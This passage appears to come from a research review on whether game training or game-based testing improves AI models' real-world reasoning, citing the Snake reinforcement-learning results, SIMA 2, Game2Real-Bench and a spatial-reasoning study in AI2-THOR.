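The Snake result is hard to extend to open-world games. A program can check each decision in Snake immediately, so the model can reason for a while and then quickly learn whether it was right. In Satisfactory, the effects of a badly placed machine may not appear for an hour. Most decisions in an open-world game are also tiny camera adjustments or a few more steps forward, which leave little to reason about.

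The training method also matters. When Xie and colleagues trained the model to imitate correct answers from the same games instead of using reinforcement learning, its mathematics scores fell. Agents for open-world games learn mostly by imitation. SIMA 2 fits this pattern in mathematics, where its loss was largest after imitation and shrank during reinforcement learning, but its losses in coding and science did not shrink.

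*Game2Real-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 1,000 puzzles from simple generated games and on 400 questions about real photographs and videos that require similar reasoning. The models' scores on the two sets correlated at 0.935, so a model that did well on one usually did well on the other.

That supports using games as tests, though only to a degree. GPT-5.6-Sol beat Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in all four categories of game puzzle, but Gemini did better in three of the four categories of real-world question. The correlation also doesn't show that models learn anything from games, because a generally stronger model would do better on both sets. When Liu, Feng and colleagues put one solved game puzzle in the prompt, several of the four models they tried got better at problems with many constraints, but all four got worse at noticing fine details, and the average score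 fell slightly. An example in a prompt is a much weaker intervention than training, so this result doesn't contradict Xie and colleagues.

There is also evidence that a model can learn about space from a simulated world without acting in it. In *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), a model called Bagel trained on questions about counting objects seen from several viewpoints in AI2-THOR's simulated rooms. Its scores on three tests of other spatial skills rose from 40.5% to 52.0%, from 39.5% to 47.5%, and from 40.0% to 50.0%. Across all 570 questions, the gain was nearly ten points, with a margin of error of about six points.

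Bagel only looked at pictures and answered questions. If this is enough to improve spatial reasoning, some of the benefit the SIMA Team expect from acting may come just from seeing 3D worlds from many angles. Researchers could check by training one copy of a model through playing a set of games and a second copy on recordings of the first one's screen, then asking both the same questions about photographs of real places.
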